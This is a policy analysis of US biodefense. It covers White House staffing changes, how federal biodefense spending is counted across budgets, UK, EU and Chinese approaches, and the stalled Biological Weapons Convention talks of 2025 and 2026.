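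The most detailed account of the later cuts is a Washington Post investigation of August 17, 2026, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Three former officials, two of whom had served under both Biden and Trump, said that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term. A large share of them worked in the pandemic office. That office peaked at 15 employees in 2024 according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, and at more than 20 experts according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, by Nikki Romanik, who helped lead the office. The difference may come from how staff on loan from other agencies were counted.

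Most of the office's work concerned natural disease. It led the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus and avian influenza, mapped federal investment in medical countermeasures, and wrote a playbook for handling outbreaks. But several former officials told NOTUS that it also got policies on biological threats finished, which requires someone to settle disputes between departments.

Trump's second administration inherited six of the office's staff, and all six had left by the end of June 2025. Early reports named Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's infectious disease institute, as the new head of the office, which relieved infectious disease experts, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*. Romanik writes that the appointment never happened and that Parker instead ran a small biosecurity team at the National Security Council. Parker resigned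 in July 2025, leaving no senior White House official responsible for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefense.

The former officials told the Post that the National Security Council's health security unit had closed, and that reorganizations had broken up the parts of the national intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. The White House then relied on a changing group of substitutes: a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the subject, and an Air Force doctor.

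The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government on research that others could misuse, had also become largely inactive. It is one of the few federal bodies concerned directly with altered pathogens. In February 2026 an opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) reported that only five of the board's 25 voting seats were filled and that it had not met since November 2024, before Trump returned to office.

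### A partial return in 2026

An Ebola outbreak that spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the spring of 2026 led the White House to revive its empty pandemic office. In early July it put Sara Brenner, a physician and former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable, but one said that nobody could run the office "as an army of one."

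Neither appointment was mainly about engineered pathogens. The White House said that Brenner, on loan from the health department, was helping respond to several ongoing outbreaks. Work on deliberate threats grew out of the administration's increasing alarm about AI. The Post reported that OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies took part in a series of briefings on biological risk. It also cited a Politico report that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. No public account gives the initiative's staff, budget or powers, so it is too early to credit it with much.

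The administration was also slow to fill posts below the White House. In April 2026, fifteen months into the term, the White House announced Sean Kaufman as its nominee to lead the health department's preparedness office, according to *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026), from the association of state health officials (ASTHO). CIDRAP's *Nominees to lead CDC, pandemic preparedness office move forward* reports that a Senate committee later approved the nomination. KFF's tracker, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, lists Brenner as head of the pandemic office and the post of global health security coordinator as vacant.

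ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reports that on November 30 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration. It is unclear whether she still runs the pandemic office. Even if she does, the office's only known specialist now also has to manage the FDA.

### The administration's case and its critics'

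The White House did not answer the Post's questions about staffing. An official said its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been developing policy for more than a year. The official also said the Biden administration's rules had been inadequate and technically limited despite the staff who wrote them. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils now shared the pandemic work to cover both domestic and global needs. Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters.

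Supporters add that the departments, rather than the White House, do most of the work. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner credits the administration with making the health department's preparedness office the backbone of civilian biodefense and returning the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to its core mission. In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, Robert O'Brien, Trump's first-term national security adviser, argues that the Biden administration failed to prepare for an attack. The Pentagon is taking on a larger role. Under the Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with the National Institutes of Health, the institutes transfer money to the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense office, which awards contracts for drugs, tests and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, biological weapons and emerging diseases.

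Critics answer that departments need someone to coordinate them. American Oversight, a watchdog group that has filed records requests about the pandemic office, points to staff cuts at health agencies and canceled vaccine research. Paul Friedrichs, the retired general who led the office under Biden, told the Post that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. Friedrichs and Romanik are defending an institution they built, and many of the other critics are anonymous. But the White House has not disputed their figures, and two of the Post's sources on the size of the old team had also worked for Trump.

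Missed deadlines are better evidence of how seriously the government takes the risk than headcount, since 30 people can produce documents that nobody uses. The Trump administration missed two deadlines it had set itself, on subjects it called urgent. Trump's 2025 order on dangerous research told the White House science office to issue new rules within 180 days, but HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) announced them on July 28, 2026, more than a year after the order. A revised policy on screening DNA orders was due in August 2025, but the government's new DNA policy came in November 2026. One former official blamed constant turnover among the staff responsible. Disagreement over the content may also have played a part, as the White House thought the Biden version of the DNA rules was weak.

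Raj Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards at AI companies are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. Someone has to watch for those triggers and have the authority to act on them, and a White House with one or two specialists in the middle of an Ebola response has little capacity to do either.

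The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, hosts the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, the successor to the panel that proposed a national strategy in 2015. It warns against treating every reorganization as decline. It argues that the separate pandemic office had split preparedness from other biodefense work and that moving those functions into the National Security Council made sense, but it objects that the administration cut the staff at the same time. It recommends adding staff at the National Security Council and putting the national security adviser in charge of biodefense, which is close to the arrangement Biden ordered in 2022. The current adviser, Marco Rubio, is also secretary of state, so the change would achieve little without a deputy and a team to do the daily work.

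## What the United States spends on biodefense

Federal departments spend billions of dollars a year on biodefense, but published totals range from less than $1 billion a year to $27 billion. Some of the variation reflects growth over time. Most of it comes from different decisions about which programs to count, because few federal programs exist only to defend against biological attack, and almost none exist only to defend against an engineered pandemic.

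For a long time the government did not try to add up its biodefense spending. As the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) explained, each department negotiated its own request with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, which sent the requests to Congress separately. No step in the process compared one department's biodefense programs with another's. In the defense authorization act for 2021, Congress required the budget office to make this comparison every year, starting with fiscal year 2023, which began in October 2022. Until then the best totals came from academics who read through the agencies' budget documents.

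### What the academic counts included

*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) puts President Obama's request for civilian biodefense in fiscal year 2014 at $6.69 billion. The total covers programs that had biodefense in their mission or project description. It excludes general disaster programs, money for pandemic influenza alone, and programs that protect only soldiers.

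Programs devoted entirely to protecting civilians from deliberate attacks came to $835 million, or 12 percent of the total. The other 88 percent went to programs with several purposes, such as grants that help hospitals cope with a surge of patients from any disaster, and basic research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on how microbes cause disease.

The $835 million had three main parts:

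- The Pentagon's share was $331 million. Nearly all of it paid for work with other countries on laboratory security, research and disease surveillance.
- The health department's share was $255 million, almost entirely for Project BioShield, which buys medical countermeasures that have little or no commercial market.
- The Department of Homeland Security's share was $250 million, for threat assessment, detection and laboratories. It included $91 million for BioWatch, a system meant to give early warning of a biological attack.

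Little of this spending targeted a new and contagious engineered pathogen. BioShield and BioWatch grew out of fear of known weapons such as anthrax.

*Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson 2017) put total funding for fiscal year 2017 at $12.9 billion. This was nearly double the total in the 2014 study, mainly because the new study covered health security instead of biodefense. More than half of the 2017 total went to broad preparedness, about 20 percent to nuclear and radiological threats, 10 percent to pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and 3 percent to chemical threats. Programs against bioterrorism made up around 13 percent, or $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion. That is twice the 2014 figure for programs devoted only to biodefense, but the two categories may not match, so spending may not have doubled.

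The academic totals were usually based on the president's request, not the enacted budget. The Virtual Biosecurity Center gives the researchers' count for the fiscal year 2012 budget as $6.42 billion, including $638 million solely for biodefense. Sell and Watson later put actual spending that year at $5.56 billion in total, 13 percent lower, and $478 million solely for biodefense, 25 percent lower. Some of the difference may come from reclassified programs, but quoting a request as spending risks an error of that size.

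### How the budget office counted

The first official count of federal biodefense spending is the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). It reports $12.1 billion enacted for fiscal year 2022 and $11.3 billion requested for 2023, across 16 departments and agencies. The health department had 59 percent of the 2023 request, the Defense Department 15 percent, and the US Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid programs, 11 percent. The Trump administration dissolved that agency in 2025, so the breakdown is out of date.

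The budget office asked each agency to list the programs that advanced the goals of the 2018 national biodefense strategy, or could be expected to. If a program also did other things, the agency estimated what percentage of it was biodefense. The budget office then sorted the money by purpose, splitting it equally when a program served several purposes.

Suppose an agency has a $300 million laboratory program and judges a third of it to be biodefense. The count then includes $100 million. If the agency says the program supports preparedness, response, surveillance and prevention, the count assigns $25 million to each, even if the laboratory spends nearly all its time on diagnostic tests. The total depends on the agency's guess about the biodefense share, and the breakdown by purpose is even less accurate.

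The count excludes the emergency money that Congress passed for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, Biden's separate request for $88.2 billion, and classified programs. The first two exclusions are reasonable for measuring what the country spends in an ordinary year, but the third omits whatever the intelligence agencies spend on tracking foreign weapons programs.

Even so, 2022 was not quite an ordinary year, because the health department was still dealing with the Omicron wave. The department's biodefense funding fell by $1.5 billion in the 2023 request, while other departments' funding rose by almost $800 million in total. The apparent cut therefore came partly from the end of an emergency and partly from the timing of contracts that the government had paid for in advance.

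Of the $11.3 billion requested for 2023, only $264 million was for prevention, or stopping outbreaks before they start. Preparedness had $5.9 billion, response $1.2 billion, and surveillance and detection $635 million. Another $2.9 billion, more than a quarter of the total, was not assigned to any category.

The table puts prevention at 2 percent of the total, or 3 percent if uncategorized money is excluded, but the budget office's summary lists it as 6 percent. The summary's other percentages match the table when uncategorized money is excluded, so the 6 percent looks like a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. The dollar figures are more reliable, since they add up to the total. Even they may overstate prevention spending, because some objectives of the 2018 strategy count toward both prevention and surveillance.

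The budget office called the categories "dated" and overlapping, wrote that they did not reflect how agencies draw up their budgets, and promised to use definitions from the 2022 strategy in later reports. The new definitions would fit the agencies' work better but make it harder to compare one year with the next.

### The largest totals

The highest figures in circulation come from 80,000 Hours, which puts American biodefense spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. It gives no source beside the numbers, but they probably come from the *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), which its notes recommend as the most current analysis of the subject. The breakdown is an interactive tool from the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group. Regan (2023), in *Introducing CSR’s new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*, describes its purpose as showing "total biodefense investments"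 across the federal budget, so it will tend to count more than a tool limited to programs with biodefense in their title.

The insurance trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025) also used a broad count, putting the agencies with biodefense roles at more than $20 billion in 2024, before the 2025 cuts.

Small changes in judgement can produce such differences. *John Edward Fogarty* (2026), an article about the congressman for whom NIH's international center is named, gives NIH's whole budget for fiscal year 2026 as $47.2 billion. Counting another tenth of that as biodefense would add almost $5 billion to the national total, even if the research stayed the same.

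The main counts compare as follows:

| Compiler | Fiscal year | Billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and Watson | 2014, requested | 0.84 | Programs solely against deliberate attacks on civilians |
| Watson and Watson | 2017 | about 1.7 | Programs against bioterrorism |
| Sell and Watson | 2014, requested | 6.69 | All civilian programs with a biodefense purpose |
| Office of Management and Budget | 2023, requested | 11.3 | Biodefense share of programs in 16 agencies, military included |
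| Office of Management and Budget | 2022, enacted | 12.1 | The same |
| Watson and Watson | 2017 | 12.9 | Health security, including nuclear and chemical threats |
| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | 17 | Biodefense, probably a very broad count |
| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | 27 | The same |

For most purposes, the budget office's $11 billion to $12 billion is the best single figure for the early 2020s. Its method is crude but documented, and the agencies that run the programs supplied the estimates. The $27 billion may be a fair measure of everything that would help in a biological emergency, but comparing it with the $6.69 billion of 2014 does not show that the government has quadrupled its effort.

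### The trend since 2001

Sell and Watson's estimates of federal civilian biodefense funding cover 2001 to 2014 and follow the same rules throughout, so they can show a trend. Funding totaled $24.4 billion over the first five years, an average of $4.9 billion a year, although fiscal year 2001 was almost over when the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters prompted the expansion. Annual funding reached $5.8 billion in 2006 and then barely changed. The estimate for 2013 was $5.9 billion, which bought less than the 2006 amount because prices had risen by roughly 15 percent.

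The total jumped to $8.2 billion in 2009 and fell back to $5.7 billion in 2010 because of Project BioShield. Congress had set aside $5.6 billion for the program in the budget law for 2004 and released the money in three installments, the last of them $2.2 billion in 2009. The program spent each installment over several years, so the spike reflects when the money was released rather than a matching jump in spending.

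BioShield is also the best example of steady government funding. A company developing a smallpox treatment has one likely customer, the government, and a ten-year fund makes it more credible that the government will still be buying when the drug is ready. When the fund ran out, Congress suggested $2.8 billion for the next five years, an average of $560 million a year, but the administration asked for $250 million for the first year.

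Total biodefense funding can also rise while programs that would matter in a pandemic of any origin remain below their earlier levels. President Obama's 2014 request was 14 percent above the 2013 estimate, mostly because it included construction money for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory for diseases that threaten livestock and can spread to people. The same request would have left the federal program that helps states and cities prepare for health emergencies 30 percent below its 2002 level, and the hospital preparedness program 46 percent below its 2006 level.

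The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) reports nearly $50 billion spent or allocated between 2001 and the spring of 2008, compared with about $41 billion for fiscal years 2001 to 2008 in Sell and Watson's series. Their series excludes purely military programs, which probably explains much of the gap.

The two organizations' figures and the budget office's all show that prevention gets very little. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's analysis of the previous year's budget found that efforts to stop states and terrorists from acquiring or using biological weapons had received less than 2 percent of the money since 2001, even though the Pentagon was proposing to double its own spending on them. The budget office's estimate of 2 or 3 percent for 2023 uses a different definition, but both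 shares are in the low single digits, though they were calculated 15 years apart under administrations of different parties.

No single data series covers the whole government's biodefense spending after 2014. The 80,000 Hours figures imply that spending grew almost 60 percent between 2019 and 2026, but consumer prices rose by more than a quarter, so the real increase was much smaller. Parts of the budget were flat. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) had $3.63 billion in both 2023 and 2024, according to its *FY 2025 President's Request*, and Biden asked for only 4 percent more for 2025.

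### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The most detailed current figures cover medical countermeasures. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), released in July, totals what four health agencies spend to develop, buy and stockpile them for civilian emergencies. Congress appropriated $6.7 billion for this work in fiscal year 2025. The agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the president requested for 2026, they would fall $33.5 billion short.

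In millions of dollars, the sums are:

| Agency or program | 2025, enacted | 2026, requested | 2027, stated need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | 2,148 | 1,783 | 13,735 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 750 | 2,052 |
| National Institutes of Health | 2,852 | 3,497 | 3,546 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 440 | 410 | 742 |
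| Food and Drug Administration | 261 | 234 | 234 |
| Total | 6,681 | 6,674 | 20,309 |

BARDA is the part of ASPR that pays companies to take promising products through late trials and into production. It accounts for $27.9 billion of the $33.5 billion gap.

The totals for 2025 and 2026 are almost identical, but the president's request for 2026 moved money from the later stages of the process to the earlier ones. NIH, which does the early research, would have gained 23 percent, while BARDA would have lost 17 percent and the stockpile 23 percent. A country that funds discovery but cannot pay for trials or purchases ends up with candidate products it cannot use. ASPR similarly warns that products in its own pipeline with no commercial market "may be lost", along with the public money already spent on developing them, if the stockpile cannot afford to take them over from BARDA.

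The agencies' estimates of need deserve some skepticism, because each agency assessed the needs of its own programs and did not weigh them against other priorities. BARDA's figure for 2027 is almost eight times its 2026 request, and it is doubtful that any agency could spend that much well in the first year. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the document had no cohesive plan of action.

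The estimated shortfall can also shrink without the country becoming better protected. In the previous edition, which covered 2023 to 2027, ASPR estimated a shortfall of $46.4 billion. The new estimate is $13 billion smaller. Part of that drop came from ASPR reducing its estimates for two Ebola treatments, a smallpox vaccine and an anthrax vaccine because the earlier ones did not match what Congress had historically appropriated or what factories could make.

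The $33.5 billion is also measured from the president's request for 2026, although Congress had passed its own budget five months before the document came out. The request and the enacted budget can differ widely. The administration first proposed cutting NIH by about 40 percent in 2026, but Congress raised its budget by $400 million, to $47.2 billion, in a law signed on February 3. Two months later the administration asked for $41 billion for fiscal year 2027. Researchers who depend on this money have to plan around two numbers that differ by billions, and they learn which one applies months into the fiscal year.

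The administration proposed a change that would make funding steadier for one of ASPR's budget lines, which supports domestic manufacturing of antibiotics and medical devices, among other things. According to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request Highlights*, the money would remain available until spent instead of expiring after two years, which would make it easier to modify contracts and change priorities. Congress would give up some control over the money.

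### Research money and the military

The agreement under which NIH transfers money to the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense office, which became a point of dispute in 2026, also makes biodefense spending harder to tally. NIH's money appears as civilian spending in ASPR's budget, which leaves out the military's own countermeasure programs, but under the agreement the Pentagon's office awards the contracts. The same money would therefore be credited to the health department in a tally of appropriations and to the military in a tally of contracts, and carelessly combining the two could count it twice.

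The case for the transfer is that the military and civilian agencies need many of the same products, and the military already has an office that buys them. An anthrax vaccine approved for use before exposure, for example, could be given to soldiers and added to the civilian stockpile. ASPR describes military programs as integral to the wider effort and says civilian agencies often draw on them to reduce costs.

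The objection is about who sets the priorities. The armed forces have to protect a mostly young and healthy population against weapons an enemy might use in battle, many of which are not contagious. A civilian program has to protect infants, pregnant women and the elderly, and gives priority to diseases that spread. If the Pentagon's office chooses products by military need, the transfer will shift money away from pandemics without changing total spending. If it keeps to the civilian priorities in the agreement, which include pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, little may change except which office signs the contracts. The list of products the office funds will be better evidence of which has happened than the size of the transfer.

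### How much targets the worst engineered threats

No official budget has a line for engineered pandemics. ASPR (2026) divides its budget among headings such as advanced research, Project BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile, and spending on an engineered pathogen could fall under any of them. Any estimate therefore has to use categories drawn up for other purposes, and it depends on assumptions that readers may want to change.

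Prevention and threat awareness are the closest official categories, since they include keeping dangerous pathogens out of the wrong hands and working out who might misuse them. The 2023 request included $464 million for the two categories, or about $625 million if the uncategorized money was divided in the same proportions as the rest. The higher figure is a reasonable ceiling for direct spending, because both categories also cover natural outbreaks, animal diseases and classic weapons. If only a fifth of the lower figure concerned engineered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, direct spending would be a little under $100 million. The defensible range is therefore about $0.1 billion to $0.6 billion a year. A fair middle value is $0.3 billion, which is less than 3 percent of the budget office's total.

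Only some of the spending on countermeasures adds to this. ASPR's five-year estimates include $1.4 billion for anthrax, $2.3 billion for smallpox, $3.0 billion for Ebola and related viruses, and about $360 million for botulism. Anthrax and botulism are not contagious, so neither could cause a pandemic. Smallpox could cause one, and it is one of the few such threats for which a stockpile might hold the right vaccine, as long as nobody had altered the virus to evade the vaccine.

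Tools that work against many pathogens are more relevant. ASPR puts about 65 percent of the five-year need under emerging diseases and products not tied to a single threat, such as broad-spectrum antivirals and vaccine technologies that manufacturers can adapt quickly. The share is high partly because it includes pandemic influenza, the largest single item, and drugs for resistant infections. If a fifth of the $6.7 billion appropriated in 2025 went to tools that would help against an unknown engineered virus, adding that $1.3 billion to the ceiling for direct spending would give about $2 billion a year, or some 18 percent of the budget office's total.

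An independent estimate falls inside this range. According to 80,000 Hours, Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher who contributed to its work, estimated worldwide spending on global catastrophic biological risks at about $1 billion a year. Lewis adjusted the total for how useful the work was, and most of it came from programs with other main purposes. The United States is probably the largest contributor, so its spending by this stricter standard could be a few hundred million dollars a year.

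Defenders of the current budget could argue that flexible vaccines and good surveillance are the right response to a pathogen nobody has seen, and that money can be useful without being labeled "engineered." The argument is strong for vaccines, which is why the upper end of the estimate is $2 billion. It is weaker for prevention, because a faster vaccine does not keep a dangerous pathogen from being made or released. Classified spending, most likely on intelligence about foreign weapons programs, could raise the lower end, but the budget office's count does not show how large that spending is.

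## What other governments and international bodies do and spend

Outside the United States, the United Kingdom's government is the easiest to judge, because it publishes a strategy, regular progress reports and a register of national risks with their probabilities. The European Union has an emergency health department and a budget, but its member states make most decisions on health and security. China has a broad law and publishes almost no figures. International efforts are weaker still, since the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors and countries were still negotiating part of the new pandemic treaty in the autumn of 2026.

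### The United Kingdom

The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), which replaced a 2018 version, aims to make the country resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030. Ministers put existing spending at about £1.5 billion ($2 billion) a year. That is about £22 per person and 0.05 percent of national income, similar to the US share of about 0.04 percent, based on the US budget office's 2023 count. The British strategy also covers crop pests and drug-resistant infections, and its total does not show how much goes to engineered pathogens.

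The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, coordinates the strategy, and named departments are responsible for each of its 15 intended outcomes. In 2025 the government merged its long-term resilience staff with its crisis unit to form the COBR Directorate (UK Government, 2026). This arrangement is more stable than the American one but shares one weakness, which is that the departments hold most of the money and the Cabinet Office can only coordinate them.

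King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* said the test of the strategy was whether investment would match its ambition. The UK Government's latest progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), published in July, includes a commitment of £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centers, including £1 billion for the animal health laboratory at Weybridge and £580 million for the defense laboratory at Porton Down. It also includes about £1 billion for a pandemic preparedness strategy that covers vaccines, treatments, surveillance and testing. Both commitments are spread over several years, so they can't be added to the £1.5 billion a year.

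The government spends far less on prevention. Over the same twelve months it spent a little more than £5 million on reducing biological threats in 52 other countries, or about £100,000 per country. That is a third of 1 percent of the yearly total. Another £15 million from a central security fund pays for trials of ways to fill gaps in British defenses.

A few items do concern altered microbes. Officials ran their first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering, and the government promised to look at legislation on the biological misuse of AI "as soon as parliamentary time allows," but set no date. Britain still has only guidance on screening DNA orders. The Starmer government, which published the progress report, left office later in 2026, and its successor will decide whether to provide the money.

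### What the British risk register says about probability

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the major risks facing the country. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding extreme cases. Officials estimate the scenario's likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster.

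The pandemic entry comes from the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The figure for a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack is from the 2023 register, as reported by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The 2026 edition still rates such an attack catastrophic and less likely than a pandemic. The other entries come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

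| Risk | Chance | Period | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | Five years | Catastrophic |
| Larger CBRN attack | 1–5% | Two years | Catastrophic |
| Medium CBRN attack | 5–25% | Two years | Moderate |
| Smaller CBRN attack | 5–25% | Two years | Limited |
| Accidental laboratory release of a pathogen | Under 0.2% | Five years | Limited |

The UK's published risk assessment gives no separate figure for a deliberate biological release. It puts a nerve agent poisoning and an attack with a contagious virus under the same headings, although only the virus could cause a pandemic. The classified assessment may separate them, since officials group the most sensitive risks before publication. According to the UK Government's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, no large deliberate chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incident has ever happened in the UK, and terrorists are more likely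 to use knives, vehicles or homemade bombs.

The impact scale also can't distinguish between the worst events, because any death toll above 1,000 gets the top score. In the 2026 pandemic scenario half the population falls ill, and an earlier edition on the UK Government's register website assumes that 2.5 percent of those cases are fatal. Together these give about 860,000 British deaths, so the top score covers death tolls that differ more than 800-fold, and it would also cover a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population.

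British officials put the chance of a severe pandemic at 5 to 25 percent over five years, or about 1 to 5.6 percent a year, which is much higher than forecasters' estimates. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates for natural and engineered pathogens that kill over 1 percent of humanity add up to about 8 percent by 2100 among superforecasters and 18 percent among biorisk experts, or 0.1 to 0.26 percent a year. The low end of the British range is about four times the experts' figure. Definitions explain part of the gap, because the official scenario assumes an unmitigated disease and the forecasters had to allow for vaccines. The British risk register is also a planning tool, which gives officials a reason to err on the high side.

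According to the register, its scenarios are meant to help planning whatever the cause, so a laboratory escape that spread worldwide would belong under the pandemic entry. The low rating for laboratory accidents is therefore less complacent than it looks, but a minister who reads the table would see no reason to spend money on laboratory safety.

### The European Union

The European Commission opened the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in September 2021, after member states had competed for masks and then bought vaccines together during the COVID-19 pandemic. HERA is a department of the Commission and has no power to direct national health ministries. Its budget for 2022 to 2027 was about €6 billion, taken mostly from existing programs for health, research and civil protection. That is around €1 billion a year, or a little over €2 per EU resident. Member states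 also pay for their own stockpiles and laboratories, and no official total combines their spending with HERA's.

HERA's standing contracts with vaccine makers are probably its most useful spending against an unknown pathogen, because the production capacity they maintain could be switched to a new virus. The Commission pays a small sum, about €160 million a year, to keep production lines ready, which would let the EU buy up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency. That is less than one dose for each of the EU's 450 million people, and no factory can start until scientists have a vaccine that works.

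In July 2025 the European Commission published a medical countermeasures strategy. It gives priority to contagious viruses with pandemic potential, viruses that spread from animals or insects, drug-resistant infections, and threats linked to war, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An engineered virus could count as either a pandemic threat or a weapon. The strategy does more to support developing and buying countermeasures than to prevent dangerous microbes from being made.

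The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, goes further on prevention. Most of it would help biotechnology companies, for instance by speeding up the approval of clinical trials. It would also place duties on firms that sell products open to misuse, including screening DNA orders, and national authorities would enforce these duties. The Act will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text. If they keep the biosecurity provisions, the EU would have binding rules where Britain has guidance.

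### China

China's Biosecurity Law took effect on April 15, 2021. It covers epidemics in people, animals and plants; biotechnology research; laboratory safety; genetic data; invasive species; drug resistance; bioterrorism; and biological weapons. The Communist Party's national security leadership directs policy, and a coordination mechanism brings the ministries together. On paper, responsibility for biosecurity therefore sits at a more senior level than it does in Washington.

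The law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organizations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. Anyone who does prohibited research faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, or more if the illegal profits are large. Most countries have no binding rules of this kind. Outsiders can't easily judge whether officials enforce the rules, because China publishes little about inspections or penalties.

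Any figure for Chinese biodefense spending is a guess. Chinese law requires governments from the county level upward to budget for disease monitoring, emergency reserves and research, but it sets no amounts. China announces its military budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, as a single total with no biological item, and its civilian budgets combine biosecurity with ordinary health and science spending. The same secrecy makes it hard to confirm or dismiss the American suspicion that China has done biological weapons work, which Beijing denies.

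### How the Biological Weapons Convention works

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, and nearly every country has joined. Members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, or to pass them on. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers altered microbes that nobody had thought of in 1972, and it allows a vaccine laboratory to keep a microbe that would be illegal in a weapons plant.

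Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention must outlaw biological weapons at home. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not a secret program whose weapons have not yet been used.

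Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, defensive research and unusual outbreaks. Many never file one, and those that do can keep theirs from the public. The system depends on states reporting honestly. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

### Why there are no inspections

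The negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory and the United States thought verification was impractical. The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons program in 1969 and thought such weapons had little military use. Both governments preferred a treaty without inspections to no treaty.

Inspecting for biological weapons is still technically difficult, as it was during the Cold War. Inspectors can count missiles and measure stocks of enriched uranium, but a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a biological weapons plant. Microbes also multiply, so a small sample can matter as much as a large stock.

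From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations of sensitive sites, visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would fail to catch cheaters and would expose defense secrets and the commercial secrets of drug companies. Supporters replied that even imperfect checks make cheating riskier, because a state would have to keep its cover story consistent across declarations, visits and staff interviews. The American objection is a strong argument against claims that inspections could prove a country innocent, but a weaker one against using them to make a large state program riskier. Such programs are the most likely to produce a pathogen worse than any found in nature. Inspections would do little about a lone attacker.

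### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The current negotiations began at the treaty's five-yearly review conference in 2022, which set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, scientific advances, international cooperation, and the treaty's organization. Members wanted the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), by CBW Events, a project that reports daily on these meetings, covers a two-week session that August. The group was still working a year later, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes its return to Geneva.

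That August session produced no agreement on substance. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), members spent much of the week in small informal groups, and the formal outcome was a brief procedural report. A seventh revision of the draft final report followed a few days later. The UK Government says members have provisionally agreed on most of the proposals. But the working group decides by consensus, so one country can hold up a package that nearly all the others accept.

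Disagreement over cooperation is one obstacle to strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. Article X obliges members to share biology for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries want more help in return for more scrutiny. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that without a protocol or supporting institution, each member decides for itself what the article requires. Wealthier countries want a standing group of scientific advisers. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that new measures should also cover attacks on agriculture and materiel. The treaty's wording already covers those threats, but adding them to the agenda will not make consensus easier.

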